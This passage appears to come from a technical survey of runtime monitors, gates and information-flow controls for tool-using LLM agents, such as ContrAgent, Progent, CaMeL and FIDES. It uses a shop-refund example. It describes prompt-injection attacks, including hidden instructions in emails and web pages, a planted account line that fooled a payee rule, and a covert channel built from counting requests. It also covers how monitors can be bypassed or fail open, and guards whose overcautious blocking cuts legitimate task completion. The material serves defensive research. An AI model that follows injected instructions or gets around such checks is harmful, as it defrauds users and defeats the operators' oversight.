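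A gate can still enforce a stricter rule about single runs. Schneider observes that every monitor meant to prevent information flow works this way. The shop could forbid all refunds in a session once any model has read an order note. As long as nothing carries over between sessions, the text of the notes then can't influence refunds. But if each lookup returns the note along with the order, the rule blocks every refund, including those the note wouldn't have affected. Provenance labels, which record where a value came from and who may read it, allow finer rules, though these also block some harmless actions.

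### What a proof covers

A proof can establish liveness and hyperproperties because it covers all runs at once. Schneider points out that a program needs no monitor if someone has proved that it obeys the policy. In proof-carrying code, the supplier delivers a program with its proof, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program.

However, the proof is about a model of the system. If the model assumes that the mail server never loses a message and the real server does, the proof remains valid even though the customer gets no email. A monitor on the real mail server would detect the loss, but only in the runs it observes. A thousand independent runs without a violation give 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of similar runs contain one, but they are weak evidence of how the system would behave if an attacker tried something new.

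*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) shows that no algorithm can decide, for every possible tool, whether it will ever attempt a forbidden action. For any program, one can build a tool that runs the program and attempts the forbidden action if the program finishes. An algorithm that could always tell whether such tools are harmless could also tell whether any program finishes, which is known to be impossible. A cautious analysis can reject every tool it cannot prove harmless, but it will reject some harmless ones too.

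Checking a single proposed action is much easier, so David and colleagues prove something about the gate that does this checking and leave the agent out of the proof. Their contracts are for agents that probe websites for security holes. The gate checks that each action's target is in scope, that the action is on the allowed list and not on the forbidden one, that the budget isn't used up, and that any declared disclosure goes to an authorised recipient. In their example, the agent may make up to 10,000 requests to one client's sites and report only to the operator's dashboard. A web page contains a hidden instruction to send the agent's findings to an outside address. If the agent tries, the gate blocks the action because the address is out of scope.

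Let P be any finite sequence of actions that an agent proposes, and let Run(P) be the actions that the gate lets through under contract C. The main theorem says that Run(P) always satisfies C. The proof goes one action at a time:

1. Before the agent does anything, the trace is empty and satisfies C.
2. If the gate refuses the next action, the trace doesn't change, so it still satisfies C.
3. If the gate allows the next action, that action has passed every test against the trace so far, so the longer trace satisfies C as well.

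This argument holds whatever the agent does, even if an attacker controls it. David and colleagues checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean. The proof is very short because the definition of the gate already contains most of what it needs. The hard part is building a real system that matches the definition, and the paper doesn't include one.

### Conditions on a gate's guarantee

The theorem applies to a real system only if the system meets four conditions. One is complete mediation, which means that every action the rule covers must pass through the gate. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them "buried deep within the bowels of the target". In the shop, money might leave through a discount code that nobody thought of as a refund. The gate must also have access to the information its rule depends on. David and colleagues note that a filter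 in the operating system can identify which server an agent contacts, but not whether an encrypted web request fetches data or submits it. A rule about the type of request therefore needs a gate that reads the request before encryption.

The gate and the records it relies on must also be tamper-proof. If the database agent can write to the table of approvals, it can create the approval that the gate checks for, even if the gate's code works correctly.

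The rule itself has to be correct. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) examined gates that decide whether an agent has finished a task, and found 47 that could pass because the thing they were meant to check was missing. All 47 were in code that had passed review and shipped. One was supposed to catch invented legal citations, but it built its search pattern from a list of known references, so it never examined an invented case from an unknown series of law reports. After repairs, the gates accepted none of 209 deliberately damaged outputs, but when the researchers tried new kinds of damage, 23.3% got through. They also found checks that took the answer from the party being checked. The shop's gate would have this fault if it read the approval from the orchestrator's request instead of the approvals table.

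Finally, the gate cannot control effects that the recorded events leave out. David and colleagues' guarantee does not cover the content of permitted messages, or information hidden in that content or in the delays between actions. If the shop's gate records only the recipient and length of each email, an email that quotes another customer's address looks the same as a harmless one. The guarantee also excludes the agent's intentions and all liveness properties.

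David and colleagues state that a gate limited to allowing or blocking actions can enforce a rule if and only if the rule depends solely on recorded information and every violation shows in a finite part of a run. But their theorem assumes both directions of this claim, so it is more of a checklist of what a future proof must show than a result about any particular gate.

### Five requirements from the shop

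The table applies all this to the shop. A passive monitor here is one that reads the trace but cannot stop anything.

| Requirement | Proof | Gate | Passive monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refund in this run exceeds $100 | Possible if the refund tool's own code contains the limit | Enforces it | Detects a violation after the payment |
| A confirmation eventually follows each refund | Possible if ordinary code sends the email and the mail server works as assumed | Cannot enforce it by blocking | Reports it as outstanding, and as failed when the session ends |
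| Text in order notes has no influence on refunds | Possible if no model that reads notes can affect refunds | Can enforce only a stricter rule | Cannot tell from one run |
| The email explains the refund truthfully | Not possible in general, for lack of a formal definition of truthful | Can check details such as the amount | Can check the same details, or use a learned judge that is sometimes wrong |
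| No possible run contains a refund above $100 | Possible for the gate's code, on the four conditions above | Enforces it in each run, but needs the proof to support the claim about all runs | One violation refutes it, but no number of clean runs proves it |

The refund limit appears twice because a claim about one run and a claim about all runs need different evidence. Suppose the shop adds a tool that issues gift cards, and the limit is meant to cover those too. The log of past runs still contains no violations, but the claim about all possible runs is unsupported until someone puts the new tool behind the gate.

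## Checking tool calls against rules before they run

ContrAgent (Xiao et al., September 2026) shows how a gate can apply rules like the shop's in practice. It checks each tool call an agent proposes, using ordinary code and no language model.

### One refund, step by step

Suppose the shop gives ContrAgent two of its rules: staff must approve a refund before payment, and no refund may exceed $100. The orchestrator has obtained approval and now asks to refund $80 for the broken lamp. ContrAgent handles the request in five steps:

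1. *Intercept.* A hook in the agent software catches the call before the refund tool receives it.
2. *Evaluate.* ContrAgent runs a fixed set of tests, called predicates, on the call and on its record of the session. Is this a call to the refund tool? Is the amount at most $100? Code answers each question with true or false by comparing numbers or matching text.
3. *Advance.* The answers move an automaton for each rule to its next state.
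4. *Decide.* If the new state means that a rule is permanently broken, ContrAgent rejects the call and removes it from the monitored trace. Here both rules still hold, so the refund tool runs.
5. *Check the result.* ContrAgent adds the tool's reply to its record of the call and checks the reply before the agent receives it.

A $900 refund would fail at step 4. ContrAgent blocks the call by default, but a rule can instead redirect the agent to a safer action or pass the decision to a person. The agent receives a short explanation, for example that it must ask for approval first.

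A rule can also require a particular next action. If the shop requires the confirmation email to come immediately after the refund, ContrAgent notifies the agent of this requirement and rejects any other call, though it still can't make the agent send the email.

### From a rule to an automaton

ContrAgent writes rules in linear temporal logic on finite traces, a language for statements about the order of events in a run that ends. The shop's two rules become

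(¬refund U approval) ∨ G ¬refund

G (refund → amount ≤ 100)

where ¬ means "not", ∨ "or", → "implies", U "until" and G "always". The first formula states that no refund happens until an approval does, or that no refund ever happens. The second states that whenever there is a refund, the amount is at most $100.

A standard construction turns any such formula into a finite automaton that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy it. The automaton for both rules together has three states:

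| State | After an approval | After a refund of up to $100 | After a larger refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Approved | Broken | Broken |
| Approved | Approved | Approved | Broken |
| Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |

Other events leave the state unchanged. A run may end in "Waiting" or "Approved", but no event leads out of "Broken", so the gate must block any call that would lead there. The automaton stays finite despite the unlimited number of possible amounts because its input shows only whether each amount is at most $100. ContrAgent stores running totals and counts in separate counters for the same reason.

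In practice, ContrAgent stores a formula for what the rest of the run must satisfy, rather than building the whole automaton, and simplifies this formula after each event. At the start, the formula contains both rules. Once staff approve, only the limit remains. An $80 refund leaves the formula unchanged, but a $900 refund reduces it to "false", and ContrAgent blocks the call. The time a check takes therefore doesn't grow with the length of the run. In one test with 38 to 65 contracts loaded, the median check took about 0.1 milliseconds. However, simplification doesn't always reveal a contradiction at once, so ContrAgent may report a violation some time after it became unavoidable.

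The automaton's memory matters because a call that is harmless on its own can be wrong depending on what came before it. Xiao and colleagues give four cases that a gate can't catch if it examines each call separately: a refund without an earlier policy check, a change to a file after a money-laundering review, a third transfer where the limit is two, and a message sent without reconfirmation after the agent has read untrusted text.

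### Telling a bad agent from a bad environment

Each contract has two automata, one for what it assumes about the environment and one for what the agent must guarantee. To keep assumptions separate from guarantees, ContrAgent sorts its predicates by whether the agent or the environment controls them. The agent controls which tools it calls, with what arguments and how often, while the environment controls tool results, user input, permissions and the actions of other agents. An assumption may use only the environment's predicates.

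The pair of automata gives one of three values during a run:

- *Idle*: the assumption has permanently failed, so the contract no longer applies.
- *Fail*: the agent has permanently broken its guarantee, and the assumption has not permanently failed.
- *Active*: neither has happened, though the agent may still have duties outstanding.

Suppose a contract assumes that the database agent always reports the price as a number, and guarantees that the orchestrator never requests more than that price. If the database agent replies "unknown", the contract becomes idle, so the shop's engineers know to check the database agent rather than the orchestrator. If the price is $80 and the orchestrator requests $95, the contract fails.

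ContrAgent rejects a call that breaks a guarantee, and it can withhold a tool result that breaks an assumption. But withholding a result doesn't undo what the tool has already done. If the refund tool pays and then returns a garbled receipt, and ContrAgent withholds that receipt, the orchestrator might try to pay again.

### A test on customer-service procedures

The SOPBench benchmark tests whether agents follow an organisation's operating procedures. Xiao and colleagues used 40 tasks from each of seven domains, including a bank, a hotel and a library, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. The procedure permits the customer's request in some tasks and forbids it in others. Success is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completes, and safety is the share of forbidden tasks in which the forbidden action doesn't happen.

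| Condition | Success | Safety | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% | None |
| Procedure in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The safety column means little without the success column, since a guard that refused everything would score 100% on safety. The second model came close to doing that. With the procedure in its prompt, the agent did fairly well on short procedures but became too cautious as they grew. Its success rate fell from 87% on tasks with one or two constraints to 18% on tasks with ten or more, while ContrAgent's was at least 77% at every length.

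ContrAgent's safety also depended less on the quality of the agent. With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, safety fell from 94% to 45% when the procedure was in the prompt, but stayed at 98% under ContrAgent. Success under ContrAgent still dropped from 90% to 68%, because blocking unsafe calls doesn't make a weaker agent better at the task.

There are two reasons to expect a lower figure in a real shop. First, Xiao and colleagues compiled their contracts from the structured constraints that SOPBench supplies for each procedure, whereas a shop would usually start from ordinary prose and risk errors in translating it. Second, the same contracts did worse on recorded runs from 23 models, catching only 75.1% of unsafe runs overall and 54.7% of those from Gemini 2.5 Flash itself. For 19 of the models, they raised false alarms on under 1% of safe runs. The paper attributes the misses to requirements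 that the contracts don't cover, but it is unclear why such gaps would cause so few misses in the live test. The 98% may therefore not carry over to other tasks.

Contracts can also show whether an agent broke any rules while reaching a correct result. The *safe success rate* is the share of tasks an agent completes correctly without breaking a rule. Xiao and colleagues applied a strict version to τ²-bench, another customer-service benchmark, counting a task only if the agent completed it without a violation in all four attempts. Claude 3.7 completed between 25% and 60% of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the domain, but its strict safe success rate was zero in every domain.

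Claude's safe success rate is low mostly because of one rule. The benchmark's policies forbid an agent to write to the user and call a tool in the same turn, and Claude did both in at least 97% of its successful runs. Without that rule, its rate rises to 59%, 26% and 19% in the three domains. In the telecom domain, o4-mini often took an action before looking up the customer's data usage, a violation that could matter far more to the customer. A safe success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rules the agent broke.

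### Prompt injection in recorded runs

SOPBench contains no attackers, so Xiao and colleagues also used AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides hostile instructions in emails, calendar entries and other tool results. They replayed published runs from 22 models and checked each recorded call as if ContrAgent had been in place.

The main rule blocks an action with side effects if its target first appeared in a tool result rather than in the user's request and is not one of the legitimate targets for the task. For example, if the user asks the agent to pay a bill and an email supplies an unknown account number, the gate blocks a payment to that account. Across all models, this reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3% and wrongly blocked 0.8% of legitimate activity.

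These rules contain nothing about the attacks, but their list of legitimate targets comes from the benchmark's reference solutions. A shop has no reference solutions and would have to build the list from its own records. Xiao and colleagues also report a lower attack rate of 1.7%, but those contracts were learned from the same attacks used to score them, so the figure is not evidence of how well they would work against new attacks.

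For GPT-4o under the benchmark's main attack, the rate fell from 47.7% to 11.1%, and the agent completed only one fewer legitimate task. A filter that uses a language model to remove unneeded tools lowered the rate to 6.84% with the same share of legitimate tasks completed, but it adds about 500 milliseconds per call, compared with 0.16 milliseconds for ContrAgent. A classifier trained to spot injected text lowered the rate to 7.95%, but it also reduced the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed from 72.6% to 41.9%.

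Replay can't show how an agent would react to a blocked call. Replay counts an attack as stopped at the first blocked call, but a live agent might try another way to cause the same harm. It might also recover and finish the user's task, which replay counts as failed.

None of the attacks that got through produced a call with a suspicious target. In 82% of them, the agent made no malicious tool call, for instance because the attack only distracted it or changed the text of its answer. In the other 18%, the agent made a harmful call using only legitimate values, as would happen if an order note persuaded the orchestrator to refund the right customer for an undamaged lamp. The rule also relies on matching text, so it may fail to trace a value that a model has reworded.

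### Two other rule languages

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, use a simpler format. Each rule names an event that triggers it, the conditions to check, and what to do if they are true. The shop's approval rule might look like this:

```
rule @unapproved_refund
trigger refund
check !staff_approved
enforce user_inspection
end
```

Here `staff_approved` is a function that someone has to write, usually in a few lines of Python. It can examine the whole run so far, so AgentSpec can express almost any condition a programmer can code. However, the rules have no fixed vocabulary to analyse, and any mistake in the function carries over to the gate. A rule can stop the agent, ask the user, run a preset action, or have the model reconsider its plan. The last option is much weaker because it lets a language model decide again what to do.

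Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on a simulated household robot with ten categories of dangerous task, such as pouring water on a laptop. The robot carried out as many as 78.57% of the tasks in a category without AgentSpec's rules and none with them, but its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. The researchers wrote these rules by hand from descriptions of the risks. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules instead, they flagged 70.96% of the dangerous cases, and 95.56% of the cases they flagged were dangerous.

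*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) restricts the language much more. A Progent policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid a tool depending on its arguments, such as "allow refund when amount ≤ 100". Rules that forbid a call take priority, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

The rules have no operators for earlier events, so history can enter only through changes to the policy. A language model writes an initial policy from the user's request and proposes updates as the agent learns more. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. Before a new policy P′ takes effect, a solver, which is a program that decides logical questions about numbers and text, checks whether

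A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

If an update only removes permissions, Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise the update needs approval. In the shop, the policy could allow no refunds at first. Once staff agree to the lamp refund, the model would propose a rule that allows $80 for that order, and Progent would ask for approval because the new policy allows more than the old one. A hostile email might trick the model into proposing a $900 rule, but that rule would also need approval.

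On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent reduced successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, a second benchmark of attacks on agents, it reduced them from 70.3% to 3.9%. However, these tests provide little evidence about the solver check, because Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user by setting Progent to approve every expansion. Most of the protection came from the initial policy, which a model wrote before reading anything hostile and which alone reduced the AgentDojo figure to 2.5%.

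*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results may cause Progent's updates to loosen its restrictions. The approval step protects against this only if the approver is careful. Shi and colleagues found that only 6% of updates on AgentDojo needed approval, so careful review may be realistic. They acknowledge that Progent doesn't prevent attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, or attacks on the agent's written answers.

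### When the trace lacks what a rule needs

Each of these systems uses rules written for a particular application. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues tested five general rules in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (October 2026). Each rule requires earlier approval for one kind of risky action: destroying data, disabling a protection, committing money, sending data out, or changing a device or its settings. They replayed recorded runs through MonPoly, an existing monitor for a temporal logic that can refer to individual payees and time limits.

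The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo and 71.8% of the attacks in STAC, a collection of 483 runs in which a series of harmless-looking calls leads up to a harmful one. But they also flagged 36 of 123 benign AgentDojo runs (29.3%, 95% interval 22.0% to 37.8%). They flagged 79.2% of the benign runs in the banking tasks, so a bank could hardly use them to block calls.

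These false alarms come more from the data than from the logic. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message and the agent then works alone, so nobody can approve anything. The rule "no payment without approval" therefore amounts to "no payment", and a list of forbidden words would give the same verdicts. The shop records its approvals, so the same rule would not flag an approved refund. Approvals aren't rare in customer service. Kekatos and colleagues found that the user gave permission before a change in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs of τ-bench, a benchmark of conversations with customers.

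More specific rules reduced false alarms. One banking rule raised an alarm only for payments to payees that hadn't appeared in earlier account data. Compared with raising an alarm on every payment, this cut false alarms from 44% to 24% of benign runs, but detection also fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. There were only 25 benign banking runs, but false alarms also fell in runs pooled from many models.

But an attacker could get around the payee rule by planting one line of text that looked like an account record, which made the monitor treat the attacker as a known payee. This worked on 94% of the banking runs that the rule would otherwise have flagged. Kekatos and colleagues fixed this by having the monitor trust a payee only if the name came back from a lookup the agent had actually made. None of the planted lines then worked, and the rule detected as many attacks as before. An attacker who controls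 the lookup tool could still defeat the rule.

Results on the R-Judge benchmark depend heavily on how well the rules fit the data. R-Judge contains 571 records of agent behaviour, 301 of them unsafe. The five general rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that most of the harm lies in the meaning of the text, where rules about calls can't detect it. But ContrAgent found 87.0% of the unsafe records, and 97.0% of its alarms were correct. Xiao and colleagues derived ContrAgent's contracts from R-Judge's own list of risks, so this result shows how well fitted rules can perform when the risks are already known.

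### Where a gate can block

A gate can stop an action only if the software around it holds the action until the gate returns a decision. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) examines where this is possible in three common technologies: LangGraph, a framework that runs an agent as a graph of steps; the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects models to tools; and Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents delegate tasks to each other. Ferrando's system, AgenticRV, adds wrappers to all three.

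| Technology | AgenticRV can block | AgenticRV can only observe |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | The start of a wrapped graph, explicit state updates, calls to guarded tools | Steps inside the graph, the routes taken between them, model output, retries |
| MCP | Wrapped tool calls and requests for data | Results, errors, cancellations |
| A2A | Outgoing messages, task requests and cancellation requests | Status updates and results from the other agent |

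The protocol wrappers also have a passive mode, so they can block only if engineers install them in blocking mode. Even then, if the shop delegates a missing-parcel case to a courier company's agent, the shop's gate can only block the outgoing request. Once the request has gone out, the shop receives status updates but can't stop anything the courier's agent does.

Ferrando also proves that a gate prevents every violation if certain conditions hold. Some are familiar, such as complete mediation, but two are easy to overlook. First, each call's check and effect must finish before the next call is checked. Suppose the shop limits total refunds on the lamp order to $80, and two requests for $80 arrive together. If the gate checks both before either payment is on record, both pass. Second, a gate that crashes or times out must block the call. If operators let calls through during a fault so that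 customers don't have to wait, the guarantee no longer holds.

A monitor for the rule "nobody ever requests an unapproved refund" permanently reports a violation after the first such request, even if the gate blocked it. If the gate refuses every call while a monitor reports a violation, one mistake by the orchestrator ends all refunds for the session. ContrAgent avoids this by removing rejected calls from the trace it checks. Ferrando recommends keeping them in a separate audit record, because a history of blocked requests is useful evidence.

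In a small controlled experiment by Ferrando, a LangGraph tool approved reports about security incidents, and an MCP tool sent them. Of eight requests to send a report, six broke a rule. The gate made no errors when it received events from both technologies, each labelled with its incident. Without the labels, it let through a report on one incident because of an approval for another. When it received only MCP events, it had no record of the approvals and blocked both legitimate reports. The cases are artificial, but the shop's first formula above has the same problem as the gate without labels, since approval for the lamp would also allow a refund for any other order in the session. The shop needs a separate automaton for each order, or a predicate that compares order numbers.

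### What a tool declares about itself

A gate's rules need to reflect what each tool does, but relying on an MCP tool's own description for this is risky. A server, the program that offers the tools, can attach four hints to each one: whether it only reads data, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with the outside world. Agent software might use these hints to skip confirmation for tools marked as read-only.

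The protocol does not guarantee that the hints are true. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires client software to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The Model Context Protocol blog (2026) gives the example of a server that labels a tool read-only, but the tool deletes the user's files. A false label like this is worse than no label, because a client should assume by default that an unlabelled tool may be destructive. The blog recommends leaving guarantees to mechanisms such as network controls and sandboxes, which limit what a program can reach.

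Some declarations are easier to check, such as a published schema saying that a refund receipt contains an order number and an amount. The Model Context Protocol specification requires a server that publishes a schema for its results to follow it, and recommends that the client check each result against it. This check catches malformed replies, but it can't detect a false receipt for $80 that fits the schema. The specification also requires servers to validate their inputs and control access. A shop that uses someone else's server has to trust that the server's developers did this, or put its own gate in front of the server.

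A gate for MCP must also keep its own history, because the July 2026 revision removed sessions from the protocol and each request is now independent (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server that needs to connect several calls can return an identifier, such as a basket number, which the model includes in later calls. But the model might include the wrong identifier, by mistake or because of instructions in a hostile email. The specification therefore advises servers that authenticate their callers to check on every call that the caller is allowed to use the identifier. The shop's gate can store each approval under its order number.

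## Keeping untrusted data from changing the plan

Gates like ContrAgent's check each tool call against rules but don't control why a model proposes it. A hostile email can therefore still lead the shop's orchestrator to make any sequence of calls the rules allow, such as cancelling a customer's other orders. A stricter approach fixes the set of possible calls before any model reads the email, then treats everything in the email as data.

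In 2023, Simon Willison proposed splitting an agent into two models to keep untrusted data from changing its plan. The *privileged model* plans the tool calls but receives only trusted instructions. The *quarantined model* reads untrusted text but has no tools. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues built CaMeL, a full system based on this design that also labels every value with its provenance.

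### A refund under CaMeL

CaMeL needs a trusted request to start from, and a customer's email isn't one. Suppose a member of the shop's staff types, "Deal with email 4127. If the item arrived broken, get approval and refund it. Otherwise, ask for a photo." The email is from the lamp customer and ends with an instruction to pay $900 to another account at once. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's design in detail. That design handles the request as follows.

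1. *Plan.* The privileged model receives the staff member's request and the tool descriptions, but not the email. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python:

```
email = read_email(4127)
claim = ask_quarantined("Which order? Did it arrive broken?", email)
order = look_up_order(claim.order_number)
if claim.broken:
    request_approval(order.number, order.price)
    refund(order.number, order.price)
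    send_email(order.customer, "We have refunded your order.")
else:
    send_email(order.customer, "Please send us a photo.")
```

2. *Read.* An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the first line. It stores the email in a variable, with a label that gives the customer as its source and the customer and staff as its permitted readers.
3. *Extract.* The interpreter passes the email to the quarantined model, which must return an order number and a true or false. Even if the model follows the injected instruction, it has no tools, and its answer has no field for an amount or an account.
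4. *Label.* The answer inherits the email's label, because anything computed from untrusted text is also untrusted.
5. *Check.* Before each tool call, the interpreter runs that tool's policy, a Python function that examines the arguments and their labels and returns "allow" or "deny". The shop's refund policy requires the amount to come from the order table. The $80 does, so the refund goes ahead once staff approve it.

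The labels matter most when the plan is flawed. Suppose the privileged model had also used the quarantined model to extract the amount and passed the result to the refund tool. The injected line could then raise the refund from $80 to $900 without changing the sequence of calls. Willison's pattern alone would not prevent this, but CaMeL's policy would deny the call because the amount is labelled as coming from the email.

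### What CaMeL guarantees

The main guarantee is *control-flow integrity*, which means that only trusted input determines which sequences of tool calls are possible. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, adapt the term from systems security. Let u be the trusted input, p(u) the program the privileged model writes from it, and d all the untrusted data that a run encounters. Then for every d,

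calls(u, d) ∈ paths(p(u))

The refund program has two paths, and no email can add a third. However, the email determines which path runs, because the value of "broken" comes from it. The guarantee is therefore weaker than noninterference, a hyperproperty that would rule out any influence from the email. CaMeL also guarantees that every call satisfies any policies written for it.

Neither guarantee ensures that the data is true. If the customer falsely writes that the lamp arrived broken, the program takes the refund path and every policy passes. An injected line could also make the quarantined model return the number of a more expensive order. A policy that compares the order's owner with the sender would limit this to the customer's own orders, but only if someone thinks to write it. A policy that accepts any amount from any source would let the careless plan pay $900.

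*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) lists further gaps. A summary of a hostile document may repeat the document's instructions to a human reader, who might follow them. If a program repeats a harmless web request once for each unit of a secret number, anyone who can count the requests learns the number. CaMeL also trusts the user's request completely, so the shop would lose the protection if it passed customers' emails to the privileged model as requests. Peters-Gill and colleagues show that protection can be lost in a similar way when one CaMeL agent instructs another.

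### The cost of planning first

A plan written in advance works badly when the request leaves the choice of action to untrusted text. If a manager says "do whatever is on my to-do list", the privileged model would have to write the program without seeing the list. Policies also block some legitimate tasks, since useful arguments often come from untrusted sources.

In 2025, Tallam and Miller reported second-hand that CaMeL originally completed 67% of tasks on AgentDojo, the prompt injection benchmark. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, it completed 49. In 22 of the other 48, the program ran but didn't do what the user wanted, which a better planning model might fix. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ten defences on five models and found CaMeL the most effective overall, but it reduced task completion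 the most on four of the five. CaMeL is also slow. In *ToolFence*, Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) measured its runtime overhead at 12.95× on a subset of tasks, against 1.63× for their own system.

### Labels in an ordinary agent loop

FIDES, a Microsoft system that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, introduced, keeps the usual agent loop, in which a model chooses each step after seeing the last result. Every message, tool result and argument carries two labels. The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted", and the confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the data. If FIDES computes z from x and y, the label of z is the join of theirs:

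label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

The join of two inputs is untrusted if either input is, and only those who may read both inputs may read it. For example, if staff and the customer may read an order but only staff may read the note attached to it, only staff may read a summary of both.

The conversation has a label too. Once the planning model reads an untrusted email, the whole conversation is labeled untrusted, and so is every tool call the model then proposes. To avoid this, FIDES hides the email in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool, send it to a quarantined model with a question, or open it and accept the restrictions that follow.

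Two basic policies use these labels. The first allows a call with serious consequences only if it comes from a trusted conversation and has trusted arguments. The second allows a call to send data out only to permitted readers. Costa and colleagues vary the policies by tool. For example, a message may contain untrusted text as long as its recipient is trusted.

In the refund case, FIDES could ask the quarantined model whether the item arrived broken and restrict the answer to true or false. The answer is then labeled as holding at most one bit of untrusted information, and a policy may allow the planning model to act on it. One bit is too little to carry an instruction, but it's enough to determine whether the shop refunds $80. Costa and colleagues left such restricted answers out of their experiments because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need them.

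FIDES guarantees *explicit secrecy*, meaning that confidential data doesn't flow directly to people who aren't allowed to read it. It still allows indirect leaks, because someone who can see which tools the agent calls may learn something about the data that influenced its choices. Preventing these leaks too would practically mean banning any publicly visible action after the agent has read a secret.

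In the 2025 tests with GPT-4o, an ordinary agent without policy checks fell for 152 attacks, and FIDES without them for 21. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either agent. The checks alone therefore stopped the attacks, and the hidden variables helped the agent to keep working under them. The percentages of tasks completed, in the absence of attacks, were:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
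|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

FIDES did worse on travel because most travel tools are allowed to run in an untrusted conversation anyway, so the variables only gave GPT-4o more chances to make mistakes. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, FIDES rose from 41% to 68% on travel.

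These figures count a task as failed if it needs an action that the policy forbids, but a real product could ask a person for approval. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an agent would need to ask. With o3-mini, an agent that needs approval for every consequential action finished 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without asking anyone. FIDES finished 50.1%, and Prudentia, a version of FIDES that tells the planning model about the labels and policies, finished 59.1%. With o4-mini, FIDES completed slightly more tasks than Prudentia when approvals were available (75.7% against 73.2%), but it needed almost twice as many approvals.

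### Checking the plan before any tool runs

CaMeL's plan has an advantage that FIDES's step-by-step choices lack, which is that the whole program exists before the first tool call. Software can therefore examine every path through it. CaMeLoT, the extension of CaMeL that Nikolaou and colleagues published in September 2026, does this in four steps:

1. It parses the program and turns it into a finite-state model, with a state for each tool call, branch and loop.
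2. It labels the states with facts such as "the plan calls the refund tool here", "the plan has already requested approval" and "the recipient comes from an untrusted source".
3. nuXmv, a model checker, tests whether every path satisfies a set of temporal formulas.
4. If one fails, nuXmv returns a counterexample, which is a path that breaks the rule. CaMeLoT describes this path in ordinary language and asks the privileged model to repair the plan.

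Two of the shop's rules could look like this:

AG(refund → approval_requested)

AG(refund → AF confirmation)

Here A means "on every path", G means "always" and F means "eventually". The second formula is the liveness rule that no gate can enforce by blocking calls. The refund program above satisfies it because the refund and the confirmation are on the same branch. If the privileged model had left out the confirmation, nuXmv would return the path from the email through the approval and the refund to the end of the program, and the model could then add the missing line. No tool has run yet, so the feedback can't contain text from the hostile email.

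The finite-state model omits the conditions on branches, so either branch can be taken, and it allows each loop to stop or continue at any point. It therefore covers all the real runs and some impossible ones. Suppose a plan pays a refund and then loops over the customer's email addresses to send a confirmation to each. In the model, the loop can end before its first pass, so nuXmv finds a run with a refund but no confirmation. CaMeLoT then rejects the plan, even if every customer has at least one address.

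CaMeLoT is equally conservative about provenance. It treats a value as untrusted unless it can establish before the run that the value will be trustworthy. But it doesn't model the values themselves or who may read them, so it can also accept plans that CaMeL later blocks.

Nikolaou and colleagues first tested how much of CaMeL's own checking could move to the planning stage. They could express 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies as formulas. The comparison on the 97 user tasks used no attacks and, with one technical exception, no repairs:

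| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Both systems complete the task | 42 |
| Both block the plan | 17 |
| Only CaMeLoT completes it | 9 |
| Only CaMeL completes it | 7 |
| Both allow the plan, but it doesn't do the task | 22 |

Excluding the last row, CaMeL and CaMeLoT agreed on 59 of 75 tasks. Most disagreements arose because CaMeL blocked a call based on facts known only during the run, such as who could read a document. Only CaMeL completed seven of the tasks, probably because of CaMeLoT's caution. Six of those seven were workspace tasks, where the trustworthiness of many tool results depends on who wrote them.

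Another test used seven rules for an agent that handles security alerts. One rule was that every incident ticket the agent opens must eventually be resolved or passed on. The researchers took one safe plan and altered it by hand to break each rule in turn. CaMeLoT caught all seven violations, while a simplified version of CaMeL that only tracked untrusted values caught one. This was expected, since they had chosen the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express. CaMeLoT also caught four bad plans that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote in response to prompts designed to produce them.

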